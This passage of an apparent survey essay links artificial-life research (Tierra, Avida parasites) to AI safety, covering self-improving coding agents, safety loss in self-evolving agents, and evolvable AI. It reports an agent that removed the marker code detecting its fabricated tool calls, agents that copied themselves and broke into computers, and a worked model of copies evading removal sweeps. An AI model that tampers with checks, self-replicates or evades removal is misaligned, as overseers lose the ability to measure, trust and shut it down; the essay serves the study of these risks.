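The proposal with the most history is to measure how predictable a search is. Researchers would run a search for a while, split it into identical copies, continue each copy with different random numbers and measure how far the copies diverge. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) describes two designs for such experiments. In a parallel replay experiment, identical populations evolve under identical conditions. In a historical difference experiment, populations first go through different histories, and researchers then look for the effects on their later evolution. Alife has early examples of both designs.

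In *Replaying the Tape*, Taylor and Hallam (1998) ran a parallel replay in Cosmos, a relative of Tierra in which programs must also collect energy to keep running. They started 19 runs with the same 64 ancestor programs and settings, changing only the number that seeds the computer's random events. Each run lasted 300,000 time steps, with at most 800 programs alive at once. Taylor and Hallam then compared every pair of runs on measures such as program length, copying time and the number of different program types.

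Several measures, such as how long programs lived, barely changed in any run. Taylor and Hallam estimated that, on the measures that did change, each run differed significantly from roughly 6 to 10 of the other 18 runs. But when they compared how much a measure changed from one sampling point to the next, instead of its level, the differences between runs almost disappeared. They concluded that evolution behaved in much the same way every time, and that small differences accumulated into different outcomes.

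They therefore advised running every experiment nine times, counting the original. If a rerun has at most a two-thirds chance of matching the original, the chance that all eight reruns match it is at most (2/3)⁸, or about 4 percent. Likewise, one harmless run of a safety test is weak evidence that the next will be harmless.

The test may exaggerate the differences, because successive measurements from one run are not independent. A population with long programs at one sampling point will usually still have them at the next. The runs also differed mostly in degree, with programs improving mainly by becoming shorter or collecting more energy. A safety researcher would care more about whether a run can produce a wholly different kind of program, such as Tierra's parasites. Cosmos programs barely interacted, so the experiment could not settle that.

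In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, Wagenaar and Adami (2004) took Avida populations that had adapted to one environment and let several copies of each evolve in a new one. This design separates the effects of chance, history and adaptation. Suppose populations A and B both start in the new environment with a fitness of 5. Three copies of A end at 10, 11 and 12, and three copies of B end at 20, 21 and 22. The differences among the copies of A are due only to chance. The gap between A's average of 11 and B's average of 21 reflects history, because the two populations arrived with different genomes. The overall rise from 5 to an average of 16 is adaptation.

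The populations adapted quickly to new environments, but their history still affected their fitness. Adaptation mattered most when the old and new environments were very different. It was slower when they were similar, and history had more influence. In both cases, populations soon lost the ability to perform computations that the new environment did not reward.

A large change in what the environment rewards can outweigh much of an open-ended search's history, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to steer the search. But unrewarded abilities can disappear. If a search rewards only performance, safe habits that do not improve performance may disappear too, even though nothing selects against safety itself.

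### The Darwin Gödel Machine

These questions became practical when *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presented a program that improves itself by rewriting its own code. Clune, who co-wrote the 2020 paper with Ecoffet, was a senior author. The program's name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the new program makes a change and then tests the result.

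The system evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model, which stays fixed, and the code that determines which tools the model has and how it goes about a task. The first agent could only run commands and view or overwrite whole files. One round works like this:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. It favors agents that score well and have few offspring, but even a poor agent has some chance.
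2. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds that feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, to check that it can still edit code, and then more tasks if it passes.
5. If the new agent works, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system discards agents that can no longer edit code.

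The first agent solved 20 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real Python software. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The gains carried over when Zhang and colleagues gave both SWE-bench agents a newer language model. With it, the first agent solved 19 percent of the tasks and the evolved one 59.5 percent. The best commercial agents of the time still scored higher.

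The archive comes from open-endedness research. In the SWE-bench run, the line of descent that led to the best agent included two agents that scored worse than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded them, just as it would have discarded the harmful mutations that preceded EQU in three of the Avida populations. Without the archive, one bad modification made later progress harder. When the original agent made all the modifications and improved agents never modified themselves, early gains tapered off.

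The system was only partly open-ended by the three levels of 2020. Its explicit incentive was mainly a benchmark score that people had chosen. It could not change the language model, the archive rules or the way it picked parents, so it could not change any drives the model had. The agents also ran in isolated environments with strict time limits. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior, but in one experiment an agent tampered with the measurement.

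That experiment concerned a fault in the language model. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes made up tool calls, for instance by writing out the results of tests it had never run. Zhang and colleagues had the agent's code insert markers whenever the model actually used a tool, so markers in the model's own text meant that it was imitating a tool call. They ran the system for 150 rounds, scoring each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided the fault in three tasks. One agent scored 1.67 without tampering with the check. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, by removing the code that inserted the markers. The model still made up tool calls, but the check could no longer detect them.

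GenProg's deletion of the answer files was the same kind of failure, because both programs disabled the measurement instead of doing the task. Zhang and colleagues had told their agents not to change the markers and had hidden the checking code from them. Tampering still happened, though it was more frequent when they left the code visible. The record of every modification was more useful afterward, because it preserved the exact edit that broke the check.

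Researchers soon built other self-improving agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive a whole family of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a later system, Hyperagents, can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. This ability adds urgency to one of Zhang and colleagues' suggestions, which was to explore adding a part of the system that no agent can modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

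### Safety loss in self-evolving agents

The marker experiment is a single case. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for a wider pattern of what they call misevolution, where agents become harmful in unintended ways as they improve themselves. They studied agents that retrain their own models, build up memories, create or import tools, or reorganize their workflows.

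In a method called Absolute Zero, a language model writes its own practice problems and learns by solving them. All the models that Shao and colleagues tested became steadily less safe during this retraining, even though the practice material contained nothing explicitly harmful. This resembles the loss of unrewarded computations in the Avida populations, although the mechanism may be quite different.

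Two other experiments compared agents before and after they had improved themselves at ordinary programming. One agent collected lessons from its past work, and the other searched for a better sequence of steps. Shao and colleagues then gave both agents requests for harmful code, and later repeated the test with a short added instruction intended to make the agents safer:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With added instruction |
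|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Sequence of steps | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Sequence of steps | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Under its new procedure, the second agent wrote three solutions and chose the best one. It tended to choose the most detailed, so working malicious code could be chosen over a harmless mock-up. A reviewer who read the procedure without testing it on harmful requests would probably have approved it.

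Decline can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent over 100 rounds and tested its safety every ten. Its safety held until round 60 and then collapsed, so a test at round 50 would have given no warning. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring good ratings.

The results for tools are weaker evidence of drift than the before-and-after experiments. On average, agents behaved unsafely in 65.5 percent of the cases in which they could make a tool and reuse it, but the researchers had built each case around a known security weakness and had no earlier, safer agent for comparison. None of the agents in the before-and-after experiments was fully open-ended, since each was getting better at a familiar kind of task, so safety can evidently erode well before a system reaches that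 point.

### Whether safety has to come first

People could avoid this control problem by not building open-ended systems, but *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argues that they would then have to give up superhuman AI. The paper bases this argument on a definition by which a system is open-ended for an observer if the things it produces ("artifacts") are both novel and learnable.

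Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing all the artifacts up to t, and let E stand for the average over chance. The two conditions are:

- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Suppose an observer stops watching after artifact 10. Her prediction error might be 0.3 for artifact 20 and 0.5 for artifact 40, because later artifacts are stranger. If she had watched until artifact 30, her error for artifact 40 might have been 0.2. Television static fails the novelty condition because she has nothing more to learn once she knows the statistics of the noise. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, since seeing past channels doesn't help her predict the next one.

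Hughes and colleagues reason that an AI system better than every human at a wide range of tasks would have to find solutions that no human had found. They argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset cannot do this indefinitely, because an observer who has learned the patterns in the data will eventually stop being surprised. The system would therefore have to gather evidence and test ideas, as scientists do. The need for new solutions follows almost from the definition of superhuman AI, but the claim that a fixed dataset is not enough is less secure. Hughes and colleagues concede that a sufficient dataset could exist in principle and argue only that nobody is likely to be able to collect it efficiently in advance. Their argument supports calling open-endedness the most promising route to superhuman AI, but not calling it essential.

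Hughes and colleagues also see safety as part of the goal. If people can no longer understand what a system produces, they can't learn from it, so it is no longer open-ended for them. They conclude that researchers should pursue safety and open-endedness "in tandem", and that a powerful system with unsolved safety problems is not worth building. But people could learn a great deal from an artifact that is still dangerous, such as the design of a new pathogen.

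Sheth and colleagues use the same definition but reach a more worrying conclusion. The novelty condition means that some future artifacts will always be harder to predict than the ones people have already examined, so a system that passes a safety test today may fail later. They list seven problems: unpredictability, the conflict between creativity and control, misalignment, poor traceability, wasted resources, harm to society, and unavoidable trade-offs between safety, speed and novelty.

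A system can be unpredictable without being dangerous. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts, but it could only make legal moves in a board game. The harm a surprise can do depends on what the system can affect. This is a reason to limit systems' real-world actions, as Sheth and colleagues recommend, at least while a system can still do useful work within those limits.

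Their claim that improving any two of safety, speed and novelty must worsen the third also looks too strong. Shao and colleagues raised one agent's refusal rate by 12.5 percentage points mainly by telling it to treat its memories as references, not rules. An instruction like that is unlikely to slow an agent down much, so current systems can probably still be made safer without losing much speed.

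Some of Sheth and colleagues' practical examples do not depend on open-endedness. In one reported incident, an agent running on the OpenClaw software began deleting a user's email after it lost an instruction to ask first. The software had dropped the instruction while compressing a long history to save space, which can happen to any agent that works for long enough. In another report, which fits their argument better, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behavior for two weeks.

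The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Sheth and colleagues say at one point that people must deal with the risks before further development, but in reply to critics they say they don't want broad limits on development, only safety analysis early enough to make deployment responsible. Hughes and colleagues could accept most of that. Sheth and colleagues go further by asking policymakers to require audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems. Their own argument implies that a single audit would soon be out of date, so they call for benchmarks that change with the system, but they do not provide one.

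## What digital ecosystems suggest about AI systems that reproduce

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed program selected which agents would have offspring. Some researchers worry about AI systems for which nobody makes that selection, so the systems that spread are those that are good at spreading. Ray deliberately created this situation inside a virtual computer in Tierra. Around the same time, others in artificial life began to warn that it could also arise outside a virtual computer.

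### An early warning

In *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* (1991), J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would create organisms that reproduce and evolve beyond their original design. They thought the effects could be larger than those of the industrial revolution or nuclear weapons, and that the organisms might be either a terrible disaster or humanity's most beautiful creation.

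Farmer and Belin's first example was the computer virus. Viruses of the time already had most of the properties they associated with life. A virus copied itself, stored a description of itself, ran on its host's energy and responded to what the computer did. But it could not evolve by itself. Viruses changed over the years mainly because programmers rewrote them, and a random change to a virus's code almost always broke it.

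In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) got around this brittleness by designing a more forgiving machine language for Tierra. It has only 32 instructions, each five bits long, so flipping any bit of an instruction produces another valid instruction. Real machine languages lack this protection. Farmer and Belin thought that robust artificial life on ordinary computers would eventually need programs that could write other programs and pursue goals in poorly specified environments. AI coding agents now do both. When they edit a program, they can choose changes that are likely to work and test them, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, so brittleness is a much weaker safeguard than it was in 1991.

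Farmer and Belin expected artificial life to arrive for economic reasons, whether or not anyone studied it. They cited a NASA study of machines that would mine aluminum on the moon and build copies of themselves, starting from only 100 metric tons of equipment. They most feared self-reproducing weapons, which might be impossible to dismantle by the time governments agreed to do so. Still, they did not want people to shun artificial life. They hoped it might become wiser than its makers, and thought much would depend on what people built it for.

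### Selection among competing AI agents

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is less confident that good intentions would be enough. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that competition could produce harmful AI even if nobody wanted it. His argument does not require an AI system that copies itself:

1. There will be many different AI agents, because companies and armed forces will develop and adapt their own.
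2. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, retrain or imitate what worked.
3. Some agents will spread more than others, because they save more money or win more contests.
4. Natural selection will therefore act on AI agents, and quickly, because new versions appear much faster than new biological generations.
5. Selection will tend to favor agents that deceive, acquire power and put their own spread ahead of human interests.
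6. Competition will push people to hand more decisions to such agents, until people lose control.

The first three steps come close to describing the ordinary software market. The fifth is much less certain, because customers also drop products that mistreat them. Whether selection favors selfish agents depends on what the people choosing between agents can see. Suppose one bookkeeping agent admits that it failed to reconcile 5 percent of accounts, while another fails just as often but marks every account as reconciled. A buyer who sees only the reported completion rates will choose the second. If auditors check a sample of the accounts, the second agent's advantage can disappear. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest for harmful traits that are hard to detect.

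### Evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the journal PNAS in April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry give a similar warning based on biology and alife experiments. Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists, and Steels is an AI and robotics researcher. The three define evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution.

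The conditions for evolution are the same four that Tierra met: replication, heredity, variation and selection. But an AI system has more ways to meet them. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, an account of the paper, explains that reproductive success could mean that a version of a system is reused, retrained, deployed or combined with others more often than its rivals. What evolves could be a whole model, a prompt, or an adapter, which is a small set of extra numerical settings that changes how a model behaves.

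Müller and colleagues distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control which systems reproduce. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment that no one controls. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had made a similar distinction between domestication and blind evolution. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that everything depends on who controls reproduction, but Müller and his co-authors replied that this control could erode.

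Researchers already breed AI components. The Brighter Side of News cites Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which evolve the instructions people give to language models, and AutoML-Zero, which rediscovered core ideas of machine learning by evolving short programs from basic mathematical operations. These systems work within limits their developers set, and according to the PNAS paper, breeding is less likely than an uncontrolled ecosystem to end in catastrophe.

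Breeding could still weaken human control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, contrasts AI with livestock. A cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping from the farm, and thousands of years of breeding have made domestic animals easier to control. AI developers select for intelligence, which also helps a system deceive people. However, breeders can select for more than one trait, and developers train their models to be obedient as well as capable, though they may be unable to tell whether the models have become obedient.

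Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) stress in *Reply to Boudry* that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behavior, and behavioral tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. If a million copies each do one task a day, they will produce about ten disasters a day.

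AI systems that reproduce would not need superhuman intelligence to cause harm. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behavior of mammals far more complex than itself. The systems would not need to be hostile either. The Brighter Side of News recounts the paper's example of cyanobacteria, whose photosynthesis filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet deadly to earlier organisms.

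These examples show that a simple replicator can do enormous harm, but not that it usually will. The release claims that an efficient self-replicating system will eventually divert resources that people need to survive. Rats and weeds also reproduce efficiently and compete with people for food, yet people have controlled them well enough to feed themselves. The claim also needs the assumption that AI would outpace human attempts to contain it.

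Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith are known partly for the idea of major evolutionary transitions, rare events in which life acquires new forms of heredity or new kinds of individual. Evolvable AI could be another such transition. The new individual might conceivably be a merger of humans and AI, but Szathmáry warns that AI could replace or dominate people. The paper is more cautious about whether the transition has begun. People still maintain all AI systems, and, according to The Brighter Side of News, the paper says known agents cannot fully replicate themselves.

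In their July reply, the three researchers cite newer experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions and broke into other computers to make unauthorized copies. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve. For natural selection to act on the copies, they would also have to acquire inherited differences that affect how well they spread.

### Parasites in Tierra

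The main evidence for what happens once all four conditions hold without a breeder comes from digital ecosystems. In Tierra, the first parasite can arise from a single flipped bit. Ray's original program used short patterns of inactive instructions as signposts, including 1100 at the start of its copying routine and 1110 at its own end. Ray describes a mutation that changes the first pattern into the second. The program then identifies the start of its copying routine as its own end, calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and produces the parasite, an offspring with no copying routine.

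This offspring cannot reproduce by itself. But when a Tierra program needs a routine, it searches nearby memory for the matching signpost, usually within 200 to 400 instructions. It may run another program's code, so the short program finds a neighbor's copying routine and uses it to copy itself. Such parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, or less than an hour on Ray's laptop.

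Ray turned off mutation and watched parasites and hosts together. The parasites were shorter, so they reproduced faster and displaced their hosts. Once hosts became scarce, many parasites could no longer find a copying routine nearby. Their failed searches counted as errors, so the reaper deleted them sooner, and the hosts recovered. The two populations kept rising and falling, much as predators and prey do in nature.

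With mutation turned on, hosts evolved defenses. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the 45-instruction parasite, which died out quickly when Ray placed it among them. Evolving populations of these programs sometimes kept parasites out for long periods, although new parasites kept appearing. Then a parasite of 51 instructions got past the defense. It was the 45-instruction parasite with one instruction replaced by seven others of unknown origin. Ray tested 14 other parasites of the same length against the resistant hosts, and all failed.

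Other programs, called hyperparasites, evolved to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyperparasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and loaded the hyperparasite's own location and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on made copies of the hyperparasite. Hyperparasites drove the parasites to extinction and filled the soup with close relatives. Some of their descendants shrank to 61 instructions by relying on similar neighbors to pass control back to them, so they could reproduce only in groups. Cheaters of 27 instructions then settled between the neighbors and captured control as it passed.

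Ray didn't score the programs in Tierra for exploiting one another, so Tierra is good evidence that parasitism can arise from replication alone. But he chose rules that allowed it. Programs could run each other's code, and selection favored short programs in the communities whose ecology he studied in detail. A parasite that has lost almost half its code does especially well under those rules.

Müller and colleagues write that in ecosystem scenarios, selfish replication "reliably" produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Tierra supports this claim for cheating and parasitism, and a hyperparasite's takeover of a processor is a crude form of manipulation. Tierra is much weaker evidence about systems whose copies cannot reach one another's code or resources. This suggests that limiting what copies of an AI system can access may matter as much as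 limiting their number.

### Parasites and complexity in Avida

Parasites in Tierra took processor time, but they also seemed to help more kinds of host survive. Ray put host programs of 20 different lengths into Tierra with mutation turned off, and only the eight shortest lengths survived. When he added one kind of parasite to the same mix, 16 lengths survived, including the parasite's. Ray did not report repeating either trial, but later researchers used Avida to test on a larger scale how parasites affect evolution.

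In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) ran 50 populations of hosts with parasites and 50 without. Every host population began with a program that could perform only NOT, the simplest of nine logic functions. Hosts could get the resources they needed by performing any of the nine, and harder functions earned nothing extra. A parasite could infect a host if they had at least one function in common, and it then took 80 percent of the host's processor time.

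EQU, the hardest function, evolved in 17 of the 50 host populations with parasites and in none of those without. That is not far short of the 23 populations in which it evolved when Lenski and colleagues also rewarded simpler functions. The parasites had much of the effect of those rewards, although nobody had designed them to make their hosts more complex. When Zaman and colleagues removed the parasites halfway through otherwise identical runs, hosts ended up simpler than those that still had parasites, but more complex than those that had never had any.

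Zaman and colleagues reject as a sufficient explanation an arms race in which each side forces the other to become more sophisticated. In Avida, a harder function gives no special protection. A host that performs only EQU is open to any parasite that also performs EQU, so hosts and parasites could have kept switching between a few simple functions forever.

The researchers attribute the result to a kind of memory in the parasite population. Most hosts performed one function, while parasites often performed four or five, including functions that earlier hosts had abandoned. A host could not escape for long by returning to an old function, so it had to find a new one, which was usually harder. To test this, the researchers removed the memory by keeping only one resistant host and then one parasite that could infect it, in each of 50 rounds. The resulting hosts were no more complex than hosts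 that had evolved without parasites.

The hosts also became better at changing function. Single mutations that switched a host from one function to another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved without them. Selection favored this ability only indirectly, because lineages that had it were more likely to escape the parasites.

When people try to detect and remove an AI system, their detectors act like the parasites. Security software that keeps a record of every earlier version of a harmful program could push surviving versions toward unfamiliar forms and favor those that change easily. The analogy has limits. Zaman and colleagues built the parasites into their experiment, whereas Tierra's evolved unaided. Each run also lasted roughly 8,000 generations, measured at the original hosts' rate of reproduction, and the most impressive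 program to evolve compared two strings of bits. If AI systems changed only by random mutation, people would probably have plenty of time to react.

### Inherited learning and borrowed parts

AI systems can design changes to their offspring instead of waiting for random mutations. Farmer and Belin saw this as the main difference between natural and artificial life. A giraffe that stretches its neck does not have longer-necked calves, but they imagined a giraffe that could see the advantage of a longer neck and edit its offspring's genes accordingly. Biologists call the inheritance of traits acquired during life Lamarckian. Human culture is Lamarckian because people teach their children what they have learned, and it changes much faster than human genes.

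AI systems can pass on what they learn in several ways. An agent can save lessons in a memory file that later agents read, as Shao and colleagues' agents did. Developers can also store what a model has learned in an adapter, or merge the numerical settings of two models. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes another possibility, in which a language model might work out what it needs to spread, find existing code that provides it and incorporate that code. It compares this to the way bacteria acquire resistance to antibiotics by taking genes from unrelated bacteria.

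Agents could spread a useful trick much faster by sharing it than by inheritance alone. Suppose one agent in 1,000 discovers such a trick, and agents that have it leave twice as many offspring as the others. If the trick passes only from parent to offspring, it takes about ten generations to reach half the population. If the agents share a code library, all of them can have it within a day. Cheating spread in much the same way among Vaid's agents, none of which reproduced.

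Defenders can also use fast inheritance. A company that finds a flaw in its agents can send a correction to every copy it controls, whereas a veterinarian has to vaccinate animals one at a time. Fast inheritance helps whichever side learns faster and reaches more copies. For AI systems running on their developers' own computers, that side is currently the developers.

### When removal selects for resistance

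The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns in a release that imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help escape that control. This is why bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics and insects to pesticides. Ofria's test in Avida had the same effect because it deleted every faster mutant except those that halted during the test.

This can happen quickly. Suppose security teams repeatedly sweep a network for unwanted copies of an AI system. Each sweep misses 1 percent of ordinary copies but 50 percent of a resistant type, which makes up one copy in 10,000 at the start. The ratio of resistant to ordinary copies therefore rises fiftyfold with each sweep. The resistant share goes from 0.01 percent to about 0.5 percent after one sweep, 20 percent after two and 93 percent after three.

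The share does not tell the teams how many copies are left, which depends on how fast the survivors multiply. Suppose there are a million copies at first, and the survivors of each sweep multiply tenfold before the next:

| Sweeps so far | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Total after regrowth | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,900 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 99,990 | 500 | 100,490 | 0.5% |
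| 2 | 9,999 | 2,500 | 12,499 | 20% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 12,500 | 13,500 | 93% |
| 4 | 100 | 62,500 | 62,600 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 10 | 312,500 | 312,510 | Nearly 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 1,562,500 | 1,562,501 | Nearly 100% |

After two sweeps, the teams would have cut the population by almost 99 percent and might reasonably think they had nearly won. Four sweeps later, there would be more copies than at the start, nearly all of them resistant.

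If survivors grew by only 50% between sweeps, each round would leave 75 resistant copies for every 100 before it. The resistant share would rise just as before, but the population would die out. Control therefore does not have to be perfect, as long as it removes even the most resistant copies faster than they can multiply. Perfect control is safer mainly because nobody knows in advance how resistant the next type will be.

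The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- some resistant copies exist before the first sweep;
- their offspring inherit the resistance;
- both types multiply equally fast between sweeps;
- every sweep works in the same way and misses the same share of each type;
- no one can reach all the copies at once.

For software that people can patch, the least realistic assumption is that sweeps never change. A security team can study a surviving copy, work out how it escaped and change the next sweep, or fix the weakness that let it onto the network, whereas medical researchers cannot redesign an antibiotic between two doses. A patch that catches resistant copies as easily as ordinary ones ends their advantage, at least until another resistant type appears.

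If every copy of a system runs in one company's data centers, the company can remove the problem altogether by switching them all off, including any that are good at hiding from a scanner. The first assumption may also fail, because computers can copy files exactly, and a million identical copies contain no resistant type unless something changes them. Large models also need expensive hardware, which makes tenfold growth between sweeps harder.

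But the assumptions become more realistic once copies spread to computers with many different owners. Some owners install patches late or never, and nobody can switch off all the machines. Developers who publish a model's weights cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded. An AI system could also do better than the calculation implies if a surviving copy learned why others had been caught and shared this with the remaining copies.

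Existing malware gives some grounds for optimism. A comment on Boudry's newsletter points out that viruses and worms have circulated since the 1980s, sometimes changing their own code to avoid detection, without coming close to taking over the internet. A security industry has developed alongside them. This is strong evidence that people can live with self-copying software. It is weaker evidence about evolvable AI, because human programmers have made most of the important improvements in malware, and a program that could devise its own improvements would be harder to defend against.

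### Limits on reproduction

Müller and colleagues propose acting on the conditions for evolution by controlling replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing what selection rewards. According to The Brighter Side of News, this would mean requiring human approval before a system deploys or hosts itself, reviewing adapters and merged models and recording their origins, and routinely testing for deception so that deceptive systems are selected against. The paper also recommends licenses, staged releases, audits and ways for people to override a system.

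The first two proposals are sounder than the third. Without replication or inherited variation, a population cannot evolve, whatever its members are like. Routine tests for deception, however, are a form of selection, and like Ofria's test, they do not remove what they fail to detect. Such tests can still help developers measure deception, as long as developers do not rely on them to eliminate it through selection.

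Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot apply these limits without a way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need them. They would examine five properties:

- whether the system can create new copies of itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next;
- whether it can vary them, for example by rewriting its own code;
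- whether rewards, benchmarks, the market or evasion of controls favor some variants over others;
- whether it has access to outside resources, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has the middle three, but its agents run in isolation and do not control their own reproduction, so the system remains on the breeder side. Giving the same agents cloud accounts and permission to launch copies could move it toward the ecosystem side without making the language model any more capable, so a test of the model's abilities alone would not detect the change.

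Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds but mostly offer rules, such as no unsupervised self-deployment and no acquisition of cloud computing without human involvement. They do not say how much variation or persistence is too much. Their most practical suggestion is to make developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of changes to prompts, memories, tools and models, much as Zhang and colleagues did for their agents' code.

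Records and approval rules work only for copies that somebody supervises. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, control over the reproduction of AI systems must be centralized, "absolute and complete". That is no longer possible once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can copy and modify them without asking. Regulators could then at most limit the computing power and network access that such copies need to spread.

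## Theories of agency and how to tell what a system wants

Ray could explain his parasites without assuming they wanted anything, because he could read all 45 of their instructions. Nobody can read a modern neural network that way, so people often predict its behavior from the goal it seems to have. Alignment research needs a firmer basis for attributing goals. The owners of the warehouse robot that follows light cannot check its goal unless they know what it means for a machine to have a goal and what evidence would reveal it.

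Alife researchers face a similar problem, since they have to decide whether something in a simulation is acting or merely moving. Some have developed a mathematical theory of when an observer may treat a system as an agent, and alignment groups have funded part of the work. So far, the theory has mostly shown how little a system's behavior reveals about its goals.

### Beliefs in a counting machine

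The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that attributing beliefs and desires to something is a stance an observer takes, and that it is worth taking when it leads to good predictions. Someone playing chess against a computer can predict its moves better by asking which move would help it win than by tracing its circuits. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) formalizes part of this idea mathematically.

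A machine in state s receives an input i and moves to a new state f(s, i). An observer proposes a reading, which assigns a belief to every state. The reading is consistent if the belief for f(s, i) is always the one a perfect reasoner would reach after starting with the belief for s and learning i. A perfect reasoner follows Bayes' rule, so it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the input under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

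Take a machine that watches a coin and stores the number of heads so far, h, and the number of tails, t. Each flip adds one to the matching count, and the machine does nothing else. An observer can read the state (h, t) as a belief about x, the coin's chance of landing heads. The belief is a Beta distribution, written Beta(h+a, t+b), which gives each possible value of x a weight proportional to

x^(h+a−1) × (1−x)^(t+b−1).

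The positive numbers a and b represent the reasoner's belief before the first flip. If the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by x, which raises the first exponent by one. This gives Beta(h+1+a, t+b), the same belief that the reading assigns to the machine's new state, (h+1, t). Tails works the same way, so the reading is consistent.

Virgo and colleagues start both counts at one, but the argument works for every positive a and b. After three heads and one tail, the same machine in the same state could have any of these beliefs:

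| a | b | Belief | Chance of heads on the next flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Beta(4, 2) | 67% |
| 10 | 10 | Beta(13, 11) | 54% |
| 1 | 9 | Beta(4, 10) | 29% |

More flips would bring these three forecasts closer together, but for any number of flips, an observer can choose a and b large enough to keep them apart. The observer can also interpret the machine quite differently, as being certain that the coin lands heads either 75 percent or 25 percent of the time. If it starts with even odds on the two types, each head triples the odds in favor of the 75 percent type and each tail divides them by three. After three heads and one tail, the odds are nine to one.

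No observer can consistently interpret a machine that counts heads and ignores tails as learning the coin's chance of heads, because a tail leaves the machine's state unchanged, and a good reasoner would treat a tail as evidence. A consistent interpretation can still attribute false beliefs to a machine. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the belief attributed to a machine that counts both settles near an even chance of heads, although anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every flip.

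A machine's workings therefore limit which beliefs an observer can attribute to it, but they do not narrow the options to one. Virgo and colleagues leave open that facts outside the machine might do that, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected for. For a neural network, the nearest equivalent is its training. But the warehouse robot's training fitted two goals equally well, so its owners could not use the training to determine which goal the robot has.

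### Adding goals

Under these interpretations, the counting machine has beliefs, but it has no goals and takes no actions. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) added both. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, an agent must choose actions with only incomplete information about the state of the world, and it earns rewards that depend on the state and the action.

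A system counts as solving such a problem if its states map consistently to beliefs about the hidden state of the world and, in every state, it takes the action that would earn the most reward in the long run if the world worked as the interpretation assumes. Biehl and Virgo call the system and the problem together an agent, so the same system paired with a different problem is a different agent.

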